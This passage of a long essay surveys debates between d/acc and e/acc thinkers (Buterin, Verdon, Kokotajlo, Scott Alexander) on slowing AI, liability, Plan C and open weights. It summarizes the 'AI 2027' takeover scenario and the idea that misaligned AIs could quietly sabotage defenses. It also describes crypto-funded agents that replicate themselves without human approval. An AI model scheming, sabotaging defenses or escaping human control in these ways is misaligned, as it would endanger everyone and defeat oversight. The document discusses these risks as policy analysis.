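so that its percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. A leader that starts 10 percent ahead will be eleven times as capable as its rival by the time the rival has grown tenfold. Nobody knows whether AI progress follows such a curve, but AI that helps build its successors, as Amodei described, could push it in that direction.

People who drop "decentralized" accept central control for the sake of safety. Buterin's extreme example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads audio and video for machines to inspect. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He points out that governments funded risky virus research that may have caused Covid, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He also told podcast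 host Rob Wiblin that many people might let their own government dominate the world, but would feel differently about one picked at random from the major powers. When Wiblin attributed his own trust in authority to growing up in Australia, Buterin replied that he was from Russia.

Safety advocates reasonably reply that some threats can't be handled by protecting every possible victim. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible.

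People who leave out "acceleration" try to slow technology down in general. Buterin thinks this does enormous harm and can't last without a totalitarian government, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He acknowledges that restraint sometimes works for a while, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far.

Accelerationists can object that d/acc requires the kind of central planner they distrust, since somebody has to decide which technologies are defensive. Buterin leaves most of these choices to the people who build and fund technology. He says the safety movement tells AI developers "you should just stop", while e/acc tells them they are already heroes, and he wants to give them something else to build. Funding this work is difficult because an open-source vaccine, for example, benefits everyone but earns its makers little. Buterin admits that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary,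 and he hopes that funding methods like Gitcoin's will help.

### Who has taken it up

The first essay won approval from people who rarely agree. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account devoted to AI doom, had ever shared approvingly. Commenters on Buterin's draft included Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, and Sriram Krishnan, then at a16z, though commenting doesn't imply agreement. Outside crypto, Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, called the essay thoughtful in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) and praised it for combining ideas that people usually set against each other.

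Wiblin also put to Buterin the cynical explanation that everyone liked the essay because it didn't take sides. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by changing what people build than by pushing for faster or slower development. That is reasonable, but people who like d/acc can still disagree completely about whether to pause AI.

The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched the most concrete program, called "def/acc", in 2024. The incubator covered the living expenses of founders of defensive start-ups for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by Britain in 2023, described the idea simply as building better defensive technology, so founders could take part without caring much about decentralization.

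The Devcon event that November was closer to Buterin's full program, with speakers on all four fields as well as neurotechnology. Buterin was pleased that people from different fields took an interest in one another's work. *In The Clouds, A d/acc podcast* also keeps the political half, defining d/acc as acceleration protected from consolidation under a central authority. The idea has a following, but an incubator and a day of talks are little evidence of whether the defenses will be ready in time.

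### If superintelligence comes first

Buterin found the objection that superintelligence may arrive before the defenses do the most compelling. His 2023 essay had not addressed it adequately, because it offered no real strategy for slowing down dangerous work. On 80,000 Hours he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 8 or 9 percent, down from about 10 percent, because AI had seemed to advance more slowly over the previous year. He thought superintelligence could arrive in five, fifty or five hundred years, and that it was worth preparing for all three possibilities.

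In "d/acc: one year later", he explained his objections to SB-1047 before giving his two answers. The bill would have required developers to safety-test a model before release if training it cost more than a set threshold, or if fine-tuning it (adapting it with further training) cost over $10 million. Developers who took too little care would also have been liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

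Buterin disagreed with the many opponents who had called the bill a threat to open source, since even Meta's open model Llama 3 probably fell under the threshold. He complained instead that the drafters had fitted the bill too closely to the technology of the day, as DeepSeek v3's low training cost soon suggested. He also thought that militaries were the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and that governments would by default exempt them and the companies that work with them. Restricting a military is much harder than updating a cost threshold, which legislators can do fairly easily, and a state legislature has little power to try.

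### Making someone pay

Buterin's first answer was liability, which would let people sue over the damage an AI causes. He notes that libertarian-leaning economists often favor liability because lawmakers don't have to predict what a dangerous model will look like, but it is hard to decide whom to sue.

Buterin would make users liable first, because they decide what an AI does. If they had to pay for harm, they would want systems that follow their intentions closely, which he likens to "mecha suits for the human mind", and would avoid ones that act on their own. Making users liable also puts less pressure on AI companies to keep their models closed, check customers' identities or cut off whole regions. Some users may be poor or anonymous, but Buterin argues that the average customer is neither, so developers would still compete to sell products that are unlikely to get customers sued. He accepts,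 though, that someone with money must also be liable.

Liability could also fall on deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service, which usually have more money than users and much influence over how safe the system is. An open model may have no deployer, since people can run it themselves. Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed, and says that if they turn out to be open, deployer liability will do little good but also little harm. His answer does little to address fears about a powerful open model.

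Developers have similar influence, but they can't control what others do with an open model after release. Removing the model's restrictions does take some effort. Buterin suggests treating liability as a tax on control. People who keep control of what they build would owe the public a share of that control (he says 20 percent), while people who give it up would owe less. But a developer could then reduce its liability by releasing a dangerous model to everyone, which it can't undo.

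Buterin's most original proposal is to make owners and operators liable for equipment that an AI takes over to do something catastrophic. If an AI hijacked a laboratory's machines to make a virus, victims could sue the laboratory even if nobody could trace who had launched the AI. Everyone with a computer or a lab would then have a reason to secure it, which is d/acc's goal. But the rule would also punish people who have been attacked. A small clinic can't defend itself against a large number of AI agents, and would probably need insurance from a company that inspects its security. Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere, because the fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

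Liability of every kind, like the rules a16z prefers, is weakest against the largest disasters. If a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Courts also have little power over militaries, as Buterin acknowledges. If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would turn next to the hardware pause.

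He says that both measures have gaps and can only provide more time, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. People would use that time to build defenses and, eventually, to connect their brains to computers so that humans become superintelligent and don't end up as AI's pets. Wiblin compared this to building an airplane around a bird, which would only slow the plane down and would soon be removed under competition. Buterin replied that intelligence is harder to specify than flight, and that developers already build AI out of human writing and video. But he conceded that competition might eventually have the effect Wiblin described, so his preferred future may also need some lasting limit on AI systems that operate without people.

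### The reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a detailed forecast with two endings. In the worse one, companies race ahead and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, activates them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin responded with an essay that July, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

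Buterin's main complaint about AI 2027 was that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defenses hardly improve. AI 2027 also predicts cures for cancer and even aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings. He didn't expect humans to win such a war cleanly, but a good chance of partial failure might deter an already powerful AI from attacking. Deterrence depends on local authorities that Consensus-1, the scenario's dominant AI, doesn't control, on defenses it can't hack all at once, and on a public it hasn't talked out of defending itself.

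Kokotajlo agreed that a trustworthy rival AI could block any particular attack. But the forecast has no such AI, because the leading companies have absorbed or beaten their competitors and all the best AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Another commenter, Abram Demski, added that these AIs would themselves build the defenses, and could quietly build them badly.

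Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that a company's employees could ask both its AI and human experts for the fifty best defensive projects. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the humans found, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list reforms OpenAI should make to avoid concentrating power, and that OpenAI isn't making most of them, but the public doesn't treat this as proof of bad intentions. He thought employees would be just as unable to agree that their AI was evil.

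The success of d/acc in this forecast therefore depends mostly on whether at least one highly capable AI remains on the human side. Buterin's measures would make such an AI much more useful, but they do little to ensure that one exists. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, showing where events would turn out differently.

Buterin and Kokotajlo agreed more than this suggests. Buterin still wanted to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no military exemption, and he supported alignment research and transparency rules. Kokotajlo shared his worry about relying on a single dominant AI.

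### Two schools of forecasting

By 2026 Buterin was treating uncertainty about timing as a political problem in its own right. On 11 July he posted on X about a deep split between people who think superintelligence could arrive before 2040 and people who see AI as one more technology. RT, a Russian state media outlet, reported the post in *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026). A well-known statement of the second view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal.

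According to RT, Buterin said he didn't know which school was right. He was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, but feared proposals that would leave control with a few governments or large companies. The same fear appears in his later dispute with Scott Alexander. In the meantime he recommended work that would be useful either way, such as cryptography and formal verification. He admitted that nobody yet had a fully satisfactory plan for the transition to superintelligence.

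His most practical suggestion was that the two schools agree in advance on indicators of serious danger, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. People who disagree about a forecast may still agree on what would change their minds. In 2024 he had praised the British government for a similar approach, building the expertise to evaluate models before regulating them much. He argued then that officials who act too early will seem to have raised a false alarm, but he also wondered whether any clear warning would come before it was too late.

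The indicators that RT reports are too vague to settle this. A severe economic crisis can have many causes, and people would argue about whether AI was to blame. The swarm of OpenAI agents helped persuade Amodei that the frontier had to slow down, but someone from the other school could see the same attacks as an ordinary failure that better security would fix.

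## What the March 2026 debate between Buterin and Verdon showed

In their March 2026 debate on a16z crypto's podcast, Buterin and Verdon defended these views. a16z crypto summed up e/acc as "go faster" and d/acc as "accelerate, but carefully, or risk losing control". The d/acc summary only partly fits what Buterin said, because the danger he stressed most was a government that nobody could escape.

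The panel leaned toward acceleration. Eddy Lazzarin's firm, a16z, invests in the field and discloses that in token projects it is "acting in its own financial interest". He has also recorded his own episode against pausing AI. Shaw Walters's company makes software for AI agents, and Verdon's makes chips. Nobody on the panel came from the AI safety movement, so Buterin had to make the case for caution. The panel's makeup doesn't make anyone's argument wrong, but it may have influenced the agenda. According to a16z crypto's chapter list, the panel spent about eight minutes on whether to slow AI down, 18 on autonomous agents and 21 on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization. Even a balanced panel would have shown only what two leaders say when challenged, not how many people agree with them.

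### Whether anyone can steer

Verdon holds that nobody can stop progress, while Buterin holds that people can at least choose which technologies come first. In a post quoted by Erdscribe, Buterin described both Ethereum and his hopes for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) as "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow".

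In the debate he gave the example of a city where some people create advanced technology while others struggle with homelessness. He called this an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" and thought it characteristic of American society, according to Coinlive, a crypto news site that relayed a report by PANews. He added that computing power alone can't speed up progress that involves people and respects their circumstances.

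The example of homelessness in rich American cities is a fair challenge to anyone who measures a civilization by its total energy use, since the total can rise while some people get nothing. It is weaker as an argument for steering, since homelessness in those cities is high largely because local rules make it hard to build housing. An accelerationist could use the same example to argue for fewer rules.

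Verdon's side of the exchange is harder to establish because Coincu's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, which draws on a report by another outlet, ChainCatcher, mixes his replies with general e/acc arguments. According to the article, he answered that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation or technical design can concentrate it, which would mean nobody needs to steer that progress. Coincu points out that the internet is a mixed precedent, because it spread control over information for a time before a handful of platforms concentrated it again.

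Buterin also questioned whether humanity can choose a slower path to AGI, which was a partial concession on feasibility, though perhaps not one prompted by anything Verdon said. The two men are therefore closer on what is likely to happen than on what people should attempt. The news summaries don't report that either man changed his mind on any point, though short summaries can easily miss a small concession.

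### Which danger is worse

According to Coinlive, Buterin named two dangers. The first was proliferation, in which a very powerful technology gets into the wrong hands and causes a catastrophe. The second, which he said keeps him awake at night, was permanent authoritarian control. He argued that AI could remove the old limits on surveillance and also let a government predict what people were about to do and suppress dissent before it formed.

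The report doesn't list losing control of AI as a third danger, though Buterin takes that risk seriously in his essays. His emphasis in the debate may reflect the concerns of the panel, which was much more likely to worry about governments than about rogue AI. But it's also consistent with the distrust of central authority he has expressed elsewhere.

Verdon also fears authoritarian control, as he made clear on Manifold. He and Buterin disagree mostly about what would cause it. Verdon thinks it would start with an authority strong enough to hold AI back. Buterin thinks it could come from AI arriving too quickly, and he proposed a four-year delay as a remedy for both authoritarian control and proliferation.

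Both could be right, since a government might build a permanent surveillance state in the name of safety, and so might a company that won an unregulated race. Choosing between them requires knowing how much power a delay would take and who would hold it.

### Four years or four hundred

Buterin said he isn't against AGI but thinks it would be safer for it to arrive in eight years than in four. In his view, a four-year delay would be worthwhile, but a four-hundred-year delay would be unacceptable.

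A simple calculation shows how someone can hold both views. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if it arrives on schedule, and each four years of preparation halves the chance. The first four-year delay cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25 and the fourth by about 0.6. Suppose also, as in the earlier estimate, that 0.25 percent of the people now alive die for each year of delay, or 1 percent for every four years. The first three delays save more lives than are lost by waiting and the fourth doesn't, so on these numbers people should wait 12 years and then go ahead.

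If the risk starts at 1 percent instead, the first four years of delay lower it by only half a percentage point, which isn't worth the wait. Verdon can therefore oppose a delay without claiming that preparation is useless, because he thinks the danger is small. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for a longer delay. It also leaves out Verdon's worry that the authority in charge of the delay would never give up its power.

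According to Coincu, e/acc supporters also argue that slowing down to build safeguards would let less scrupulous developers pull ahead. Like Andreessen's worry about China, this is mainly an argument against a delay by only one company or country.

Buterin has since become more definite. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported in November that he was backing a slowdown in the race to build AI data centers, whereas in July he had only been open to one. Tokens linked to AI had fallen 29.7 percent in the 30 days before the report, about three times as much as bitcoin. There is no particular reason to attribute the fall to Buterin, but it is a reminder that many people following this argument own assets whose prices depend on enthusiasm about AI.

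### Open models on other people's chips

The panel spent 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and "local intelligence", meaning AI that runs on a person's own device. Buterin and Verdon both favor open source. Open weights prevent a company from withdrawing a model or quietly changing it, and users who run the model on their own device keep the company from reading what they ask. Open hardware matters because someone who runs an open model on a closed chip still has to trust that the chip's maker hasn't built in a back door.

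Coincu says the strongest e/acc criticism of decentralized safeguards is that they don't give people the ability to train the next model. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, which blockchain voting doesn't provide. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC makes them, and a few cloud companies own the largest clusters.

The criticism is sound, but it also counts against e/acc. Verdon relies on competition to spread power, and competition can't do that very well if only a few companies can afford to enter. His company, Extropic, is trying to solve this by making chips that run AI on far less energy. If it succeeds, many more people will be able to run powerful systems, including some whose access Buterin would count as proliferation. Open models and cheap chips protect people from companies and governments, but not from other people who use the same technology to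 do harm.

### Crypto as a layer of trust

The panel's longest chapter covered autonomous agents and artificial life, and led into a discussion of crypto as a "trust layer" between humans and AI. Buterin had argued about such agents shortly before the panel, after a developer who posts as Sigil announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human" and called it the beginning of Web 4.0. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* described his objection that giving AI more autonomy without strong alignment to human interests could increase the risk to everyone.

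Crypto makes this kind of agent much easier to build. Banks require a customer's legal identity, but a crypto wallet requires only a private key, which a program can hold. The program can then take payment for work, rent a server with the money, and pay for a second server to run a copy of itself. No person has to approve any of these steps. This is a difficulty for people who want crypto to help humans trust AI, because it also makes AI less dependent on humans.

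Coincu credits Buterin with several ideas for using crypto as a safeguard. Decentralized identity systems would let people prove things about themselves without giving all their records to one authority that could use AI to search them. Zero-knowledge proofs would let outsiders audit an AI's decisions. A developer could publish a mathematical fingerprint of an approved model, then attach to each answer a proof that this model produced it, without revealing the parameters. A customer would know that the developer hadn't swapped in another model, but not whether the approved model was safe or what else the developer was training.

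Buterin's most ambitious idea is to have a network of interested parties, instead of a company's board, vote on how to deploy an AI system. The e/acc side has two good objections. The first is that voting is too slow, because AI changes within weeks and a proposal on a blockchain can take weeks just to attract enough votes to count. The second is that the AI company under supervision could buy the result. These systems usually give one vote per token, so if the owners of only 10 percent of the tokens take part, anyone with a little over 5 percent can decide the vote. Buterin has criticized token voting for years on similar grounds.

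Most of Buterin's proposals have not yet been implemented. Coincu noted that no Ethereum Improvement Proposal, the formal document developers use to suggest a change to the network, dealt directly with AI governance. For now, the case for crypto as a trust layer is stronger for narrow jobs, such as showing who authorized a payment, than for deciding what an AI company may build.

### What they agree on, and what the rest depends on

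Buterin and Verdon both oppose leaving AI under the control of a few governments or companies. Both want open source AI and want humanity to develop AI far beyond what exists today. Neither thinks a global slowdown would be easy to achieve. Most AI safety advocates would also oppose such concentrated control, and many would agree that a slowdown wouldn't be easy, but a good number would object to open weights for the most capable models.

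Each remaining dispute combines a question that evidence could settle with one that it couldn't.

| Dispute | Question of fact | Difference of values |
|---|---|---|
| Steering AI | Would rival companies and states keep to a slower path? | How much coercion is acceptable to change course |
| Concentrated power | Does open competition shrink a leader's advantage or increase it? | Whether a dictatorship is worse than a disaster nobody had the power to prevent |
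| Delay | How large is the risk, and how fast does preparation reduce it? | How to weigh people who die waiting against future generations |
| Open models and hardware | Do they help defenders more than attackers? | Whether people have a right to run any code they like |
| Crypto as a trust layer | Can networks check AI systems and make decisions quickly enough? | Who deserves a vote |

The question about a leader's advantage probably matters most, because both men's plans depend on nobody getting too far ahead. Buterin had told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the worst case would be a sudden jump. Whoever first made a major discovery, such as a way to multiply available compute by 100, could immediately use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else, and then take over. In that case, Verdon's competing systems would soon fall behind, and Buterin's defenses would be outmatched. If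 progress is gradual and ideas leak quickly, Verdon's hopes for competition look much more reasonable.

No amount of evidence would resolve all of the disagreement between Buterin and Verdon. If both men knew that AI would replace humanity with conscious machines that captured far more energy, Buterin would consider it a catastrophe, but Verdon, as a post-humanist, might not.

### Verdon against Leahy

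Verdon had faced a tougher opponent in early 2024, when he debated Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy didn't share Verdon's enthusiasm for acceleration and spent much of the debate questioning him about his principles. He also argued that a society has to limit competition, and that those limits, like all laws, ultimately depend on force.

Verdon made at least one important concession in his debate with Connor Leahy. A listener who considered himself somewhat closer to e/acc in practice complained in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* that Verdon kept dodging fairly direct questions. But about an hour in, Verdon agreed that it was possible some technologies should be banned. He also briefly accepted that he valued things other than growth and the capture of free energy for their own sake. Afterwards he accused Leahy of grandstanding and resumed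 posting memes.

Verdon's main position seems to have changed little since then. In the debate with Buterin he again presented acceleration as the cure for concentrated power, and on Manifold he again measured a civilization's success by the free energy it captures. He has conceded that a ban could be justified, but he hasn't proposed one. The different formats may partly explain this, since Leahy could press him on a single hypothetical for several minutes, while the 2026 panel had four speakers and many topics. Given his concession, though, his objection to limits on AI depends on how dangerous AI is and whether anyone can be trusted to enforce them.

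## The dispute over racing ahead and open models

In November 2026 Buterin took issue with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write "AI 2027". Buterin has counted Alexander among his top five heroes since he was a teenager. Alexander already believed that AI was dangerous enough to be worth delaying, a point Buterin had to argue when he debated Verdon. Buterin and Alexander would both welcome a worldwide slowdown, but they disagree about what safety-minded people should do if it never comes, especially whether to help the more careful companies get ahead of the rest.

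### Two plans and a slogan

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) sorted a set of plans from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", into two kinds. Plan A is to work for a global pause, preferably lasting decades. People would use the time to research alignment or ways of making humans more intelligent, or to strengthen the pause so it could last indefinitely.

Plan C is for a world where nobody manages to stop the race. Companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause together for the length of their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release their superintelligence just before that competitor could release its own. Alexander wants them to pause as late as possible so they can do the research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous and says it has many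 subtle points to get right, but he finds it hard to think of a better one if a global pause doesn't come in time.

He uses the name SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for a view he thinks has become too popular among people worried about AI. As he describes it, SURA holds that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its competitors continue. It also holds that the company's employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is morally better than its rivals, and that a country such as the United States should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever China does. He complains that SURA has no plan in case the race continues anyway.

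People often confuse this with a mutual pause. In Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter proposes that America and China both stop training new models while existing ones keep running. The opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses. Alexander wrote the dialogue out of exasperation with the opponent, so his attack on SURA doesn't mean he has given up on pausing.

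### The value of a backup

Alexander says that until about 2023, people in AI safety thought a global pause was very unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT alerted the public, they put more effort into Plan A. He thinks that was right, but that they have now overcorrected. He says some newer members of the community suspect that Plan C is an accelerationist plot, and others would ruin its chances for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

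Some made-up numbers show why this would worry him. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 10 percent, and humanity survives 90 percent of the time with a pause and 40 percent of the time under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 45 percent.

Four-fifths of that comes from Plan C, even though Plan A is much safer. If a wave of resignations cut Plan C's success rate from 40 to 35 percent, the resignations would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10 to about 18 percent to offset the loss.

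The result changes if alignment is very hard. If Plan C has only a 5 percent chance of working, resignations that destroyed it would still be worthwhile, provided they raised the chance of a pause above 15 percent. Much of the argument about SURA is therefore about how likely a rushed attempt at alignment is to succeed.

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks you need a "damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. He also doubts that SURA harms Plan C much in practice. He thinks extreme versions could, but he expects reasonable ones to help slightly, though he isn't sure. This seems plausible, since a few well-publicized resignations might push a company to keep its safety promises, but less so if most of the alignment team leaves.

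A global pause faces serious obstacles. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz lists the usual criticisms, and the first two are that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either. People who find these convincing will want a backup, but it doesn't have to be Plan C.

The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed one alternative. A company would announce that it had stopped training frontier models, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move people to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If other companies didn't follow, it would resume training. A three-month pause would lose the company about three months of its lead, which is a real loss but far from surrender. Irving says that Alexander admits, deep in his post, to arguing against a weaker version of the idea.

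Irving also disputes the assumption that a company would find it easier to promise "we will pause if you do" than to simply pause. To keep that promise, its managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really paused, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. They would face the same problem when deciding whether to resume, but by then they would at least have paused once.

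In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. He argues that extra monitoring and delays cost money, so a careful company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and thinks pausing now would waste the lead. The company Mechanize, which was hiring software engineers, sponsored his post, though he says this didn't affect his views.

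Another of Decker's points counts against Plan C, although he doesn't use it that way. He argues that nobody will ever be certain of having solved alignment, so a pause that lasts until then would never end. But under Plan C, a company has to decide whether its AI is safe enough within a few months, on a deadline set by a competitor. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a writer who posts as CA23 (2026) thinks that Anthropic is following something much like Plan C and will probably have less than a month's lead to use.

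### What if everyone did it?

Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds that he learned from Alexander himself. He admires Alexander's essays of the 2010s for the simple principle that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He relates this principle to the Golden Rule and to Kant. In one of these essays, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people.

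Buterin then gives the example of the Bitcoin block size war, in which users fought for years over how much data each block should hold. Some wanted bigger blocks to keep payments cheap, while others wanted smaller blocks so that ordinary people could run the software. He quotes a Chinese podcast that described the dispute as a tragedy in which two right things collide and one must die. He suspects that most human conflicts may be like this. If so, people who show their opponents no mercy because they are sure they are right will do enormous damage, however good their intentions.

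A lead in AI gives power to whoever has it, whatever their aims. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin argued that if several laboratories followed Plan C, they would race one another. Each might see faster work or weaker safeguards at another laboratory as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public.

Plan C works much better if followers are slow to copy the leaders. Suppose two careful companies are level with each other and four months ahead of a careless one, and each finds a way to save two months of development. If the careless company doesn't speed up, the careful companies' lead grows to six months, which is what Alexander wants. If it copies their methods and also saves two months, their lead stays at four months and superintelligence arrives two months earlier, leaving everyone less time to build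 defenses or negotiate a pause.

One reply to Buterin is that Alexander wants only the most careful companies to stay ahead, and only if no one will agree to stop. That might be a good rule for everyone if they could agree on which companies were the most careful, but each company would probably name itself. Buterin also doubts two of the plan's technical premises: that companies can align a very powerful system at all, and that they can separate what makes it capable from what makes it safe.

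### Small coalitions and nationalism

Buterin thinks that AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, a large coalition looks for rules that people who distrust each other can all accept, while a small one tries to put the right few people in charge. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he compared this shift with older ideals in technology, such as open-source software and internet protocols that anyone can use without permission. People now argue much more about which companies or countries should control the most powerful systems. He also warned that pressure to keep a lead would reward secrecy and that insiders would trust fewer and fewer people.

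This is why Buterin's essay sets Alexander's passage on Plan C next to an openly nationalist post by Suhail, an American tech entrepreneur, which Buterin calls domineering and jingoistic. He grants that the tone is completely different and that Alexander is trying to do the right thing under bad incentives. But he says that "functionally" the two plans are basically the same: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

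That overstates what Alexander wants. A nationalist has no reason to prefer a pause that includes China, and needn't stop to do safety research after getting ahead. The later EconoTimes article also describes Plan C as one company's attempt to halt rival development globally, but Alexander defines it as the careful companies pausing only themselves. However, many people expect the first superintelligence to give its makers the power to stop everyone else. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy ends in a gamble on a "pivotal act", which usually means a single action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

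Buterin's comparison works better from the point of view of someone in Nairobi or Shanghai. Until the last few months, either plan would look to them like an American company racing to get ahead of the world, and they couldn't check whether it meant to stop. According to EconoTimes, Buterin added that the big laboratories' plans for sharing the gains mostly concern people in their own countries, and that nobody elsewhere has a legally binding claim to a share. In his essay, he worries about a small group in one country deciding who will be "a second-class, first-class and business-class citizen". An aligned superintelligence wouldn't necessarily fix this, because it might do exactly what its owners want and still leave most of humanity with nothing.

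### Surrender, or refusing to join

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X, in which he repeated that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the companies most serious about alignment. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on a pause, but denied that people who try for a fair bargain and don't get it should then pressure the better side to give up.

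He offered several analogies. He thinks countries should go to great lengths to avoid war, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but he doesn't think any country should disarm while its enemies stay armed. He votes for Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and he stays on Twitter, which he hates, so that bad people don't dominate it.

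Pace thought other analogies fitted better. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, and promises to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops one group, should reward the other or arrest its members too. In another, a country is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to take power by threatening human extinction. A second country races to make the same threat first, so that it can seize power and then disempower its rival.

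Part of the disagreement is over who can act. Pace imagines a government strong enough to stop both sides, and Alexander would presumably want it to, since that is close to Plan A. But Alexander is asking what to do when no such government has stepped in. Pace's last analogy avoids this difficulty because it is about an employee of an AI safety company who has to decide whether to stay. The employee has learned that the company is going to build a doomsday device, as a competitor already is, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety".

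That decision depends a lot on how much "slightly" means. If the careful company's AI would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and its rival's a 50 percent chance, an employee who stays is a bit like the Ukrainian soldier. If the chances are 45 and 50 percent, Pace's comparison fits much better. The analogies can't show which figures are closer to the truth.

Buterin asks less of employees than Alexander's definition of SURA requires. EconoTimes reports that he presented quitting and speaking out as one option for people who find frontier work too dangerous. He also suggested they could move to work that is entirely for social benefit, or leave the field quietly and with dignity.

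### Weights that nobody can recall

Many AI safety advocates would disagree with Buterin even more about open weights. He sympathizes with the laboratories that release them, in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take seriously people who call these laboratories "distillation attackers". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and critics use the label for laboratories that do this with a closed company's model without permission. According to the later EconoTimes article, he doesn't want people to judge all these laboratories under one label.

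EconoTimes reports political and defensive reasons for his view. If the best models are all closed, whole countries will depend on a few companies that can raise prices or refuse service. Open weights reduce those companies' advantage. They also give defensive tools to people the companies might not serve, such as volunteers who maintain a small open-source project.

Releasing a model's weights is risky because nobody can take them back. When a company discovers that its closed model helps people design viruses, it can start blocking those requests the same day. But if it has released the weights, people who already have a copy can keep using it and can retrain it to remove any safeguards.

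Open weights also undermine Plan C. If a laboratory releases a model only two months behind the leaders, the careful companies have a lead of at most about two months to use up, whatever the laboratory's intentions. Anyone with enough chips can also try to improve that model. A supporter of Plan C therefore has good reason to resent distillation, even though the closed companies trained their own models on a vast amount of other people's writing.

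Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, gave an example of why closed models' lead over open ones can be useful. In early December, the American government and companies including Google and Anthropic urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, codes and signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz warned that AI would break things nobody had thought of, and that the consequences could be terrifying, especially if closed American models "did not have a large capabilities lead". If a model could find a practical way to forge the signatures that protect crypto users' coins, those users would want developers to have the model for some months before thieves did.

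Buterin's answer, according to EconoTimes, is to combine public access to models with defenses spread among many parties, cryptographic checks and international oversight. This is d/acc again, and it is more convincing for some dangers than for others. Developers can use an open model to find a flaw in their software and send out a fix within days. But if the same model helps someone engineer a virus, people will need vaccines and clean air, which take months or years to provide. The weights spread as fast as people can download them, so for biology the defenses would have to be in place before the release, and by Buterin's own account most of them aren't.

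His case is also stronger for laboratories that are some way behind the leaders. If people can already download a comparable model, releasing another adds little danger and gives users more choice. That argument doesn't apply to the first laboratory to release a model with a dangerous new ability.

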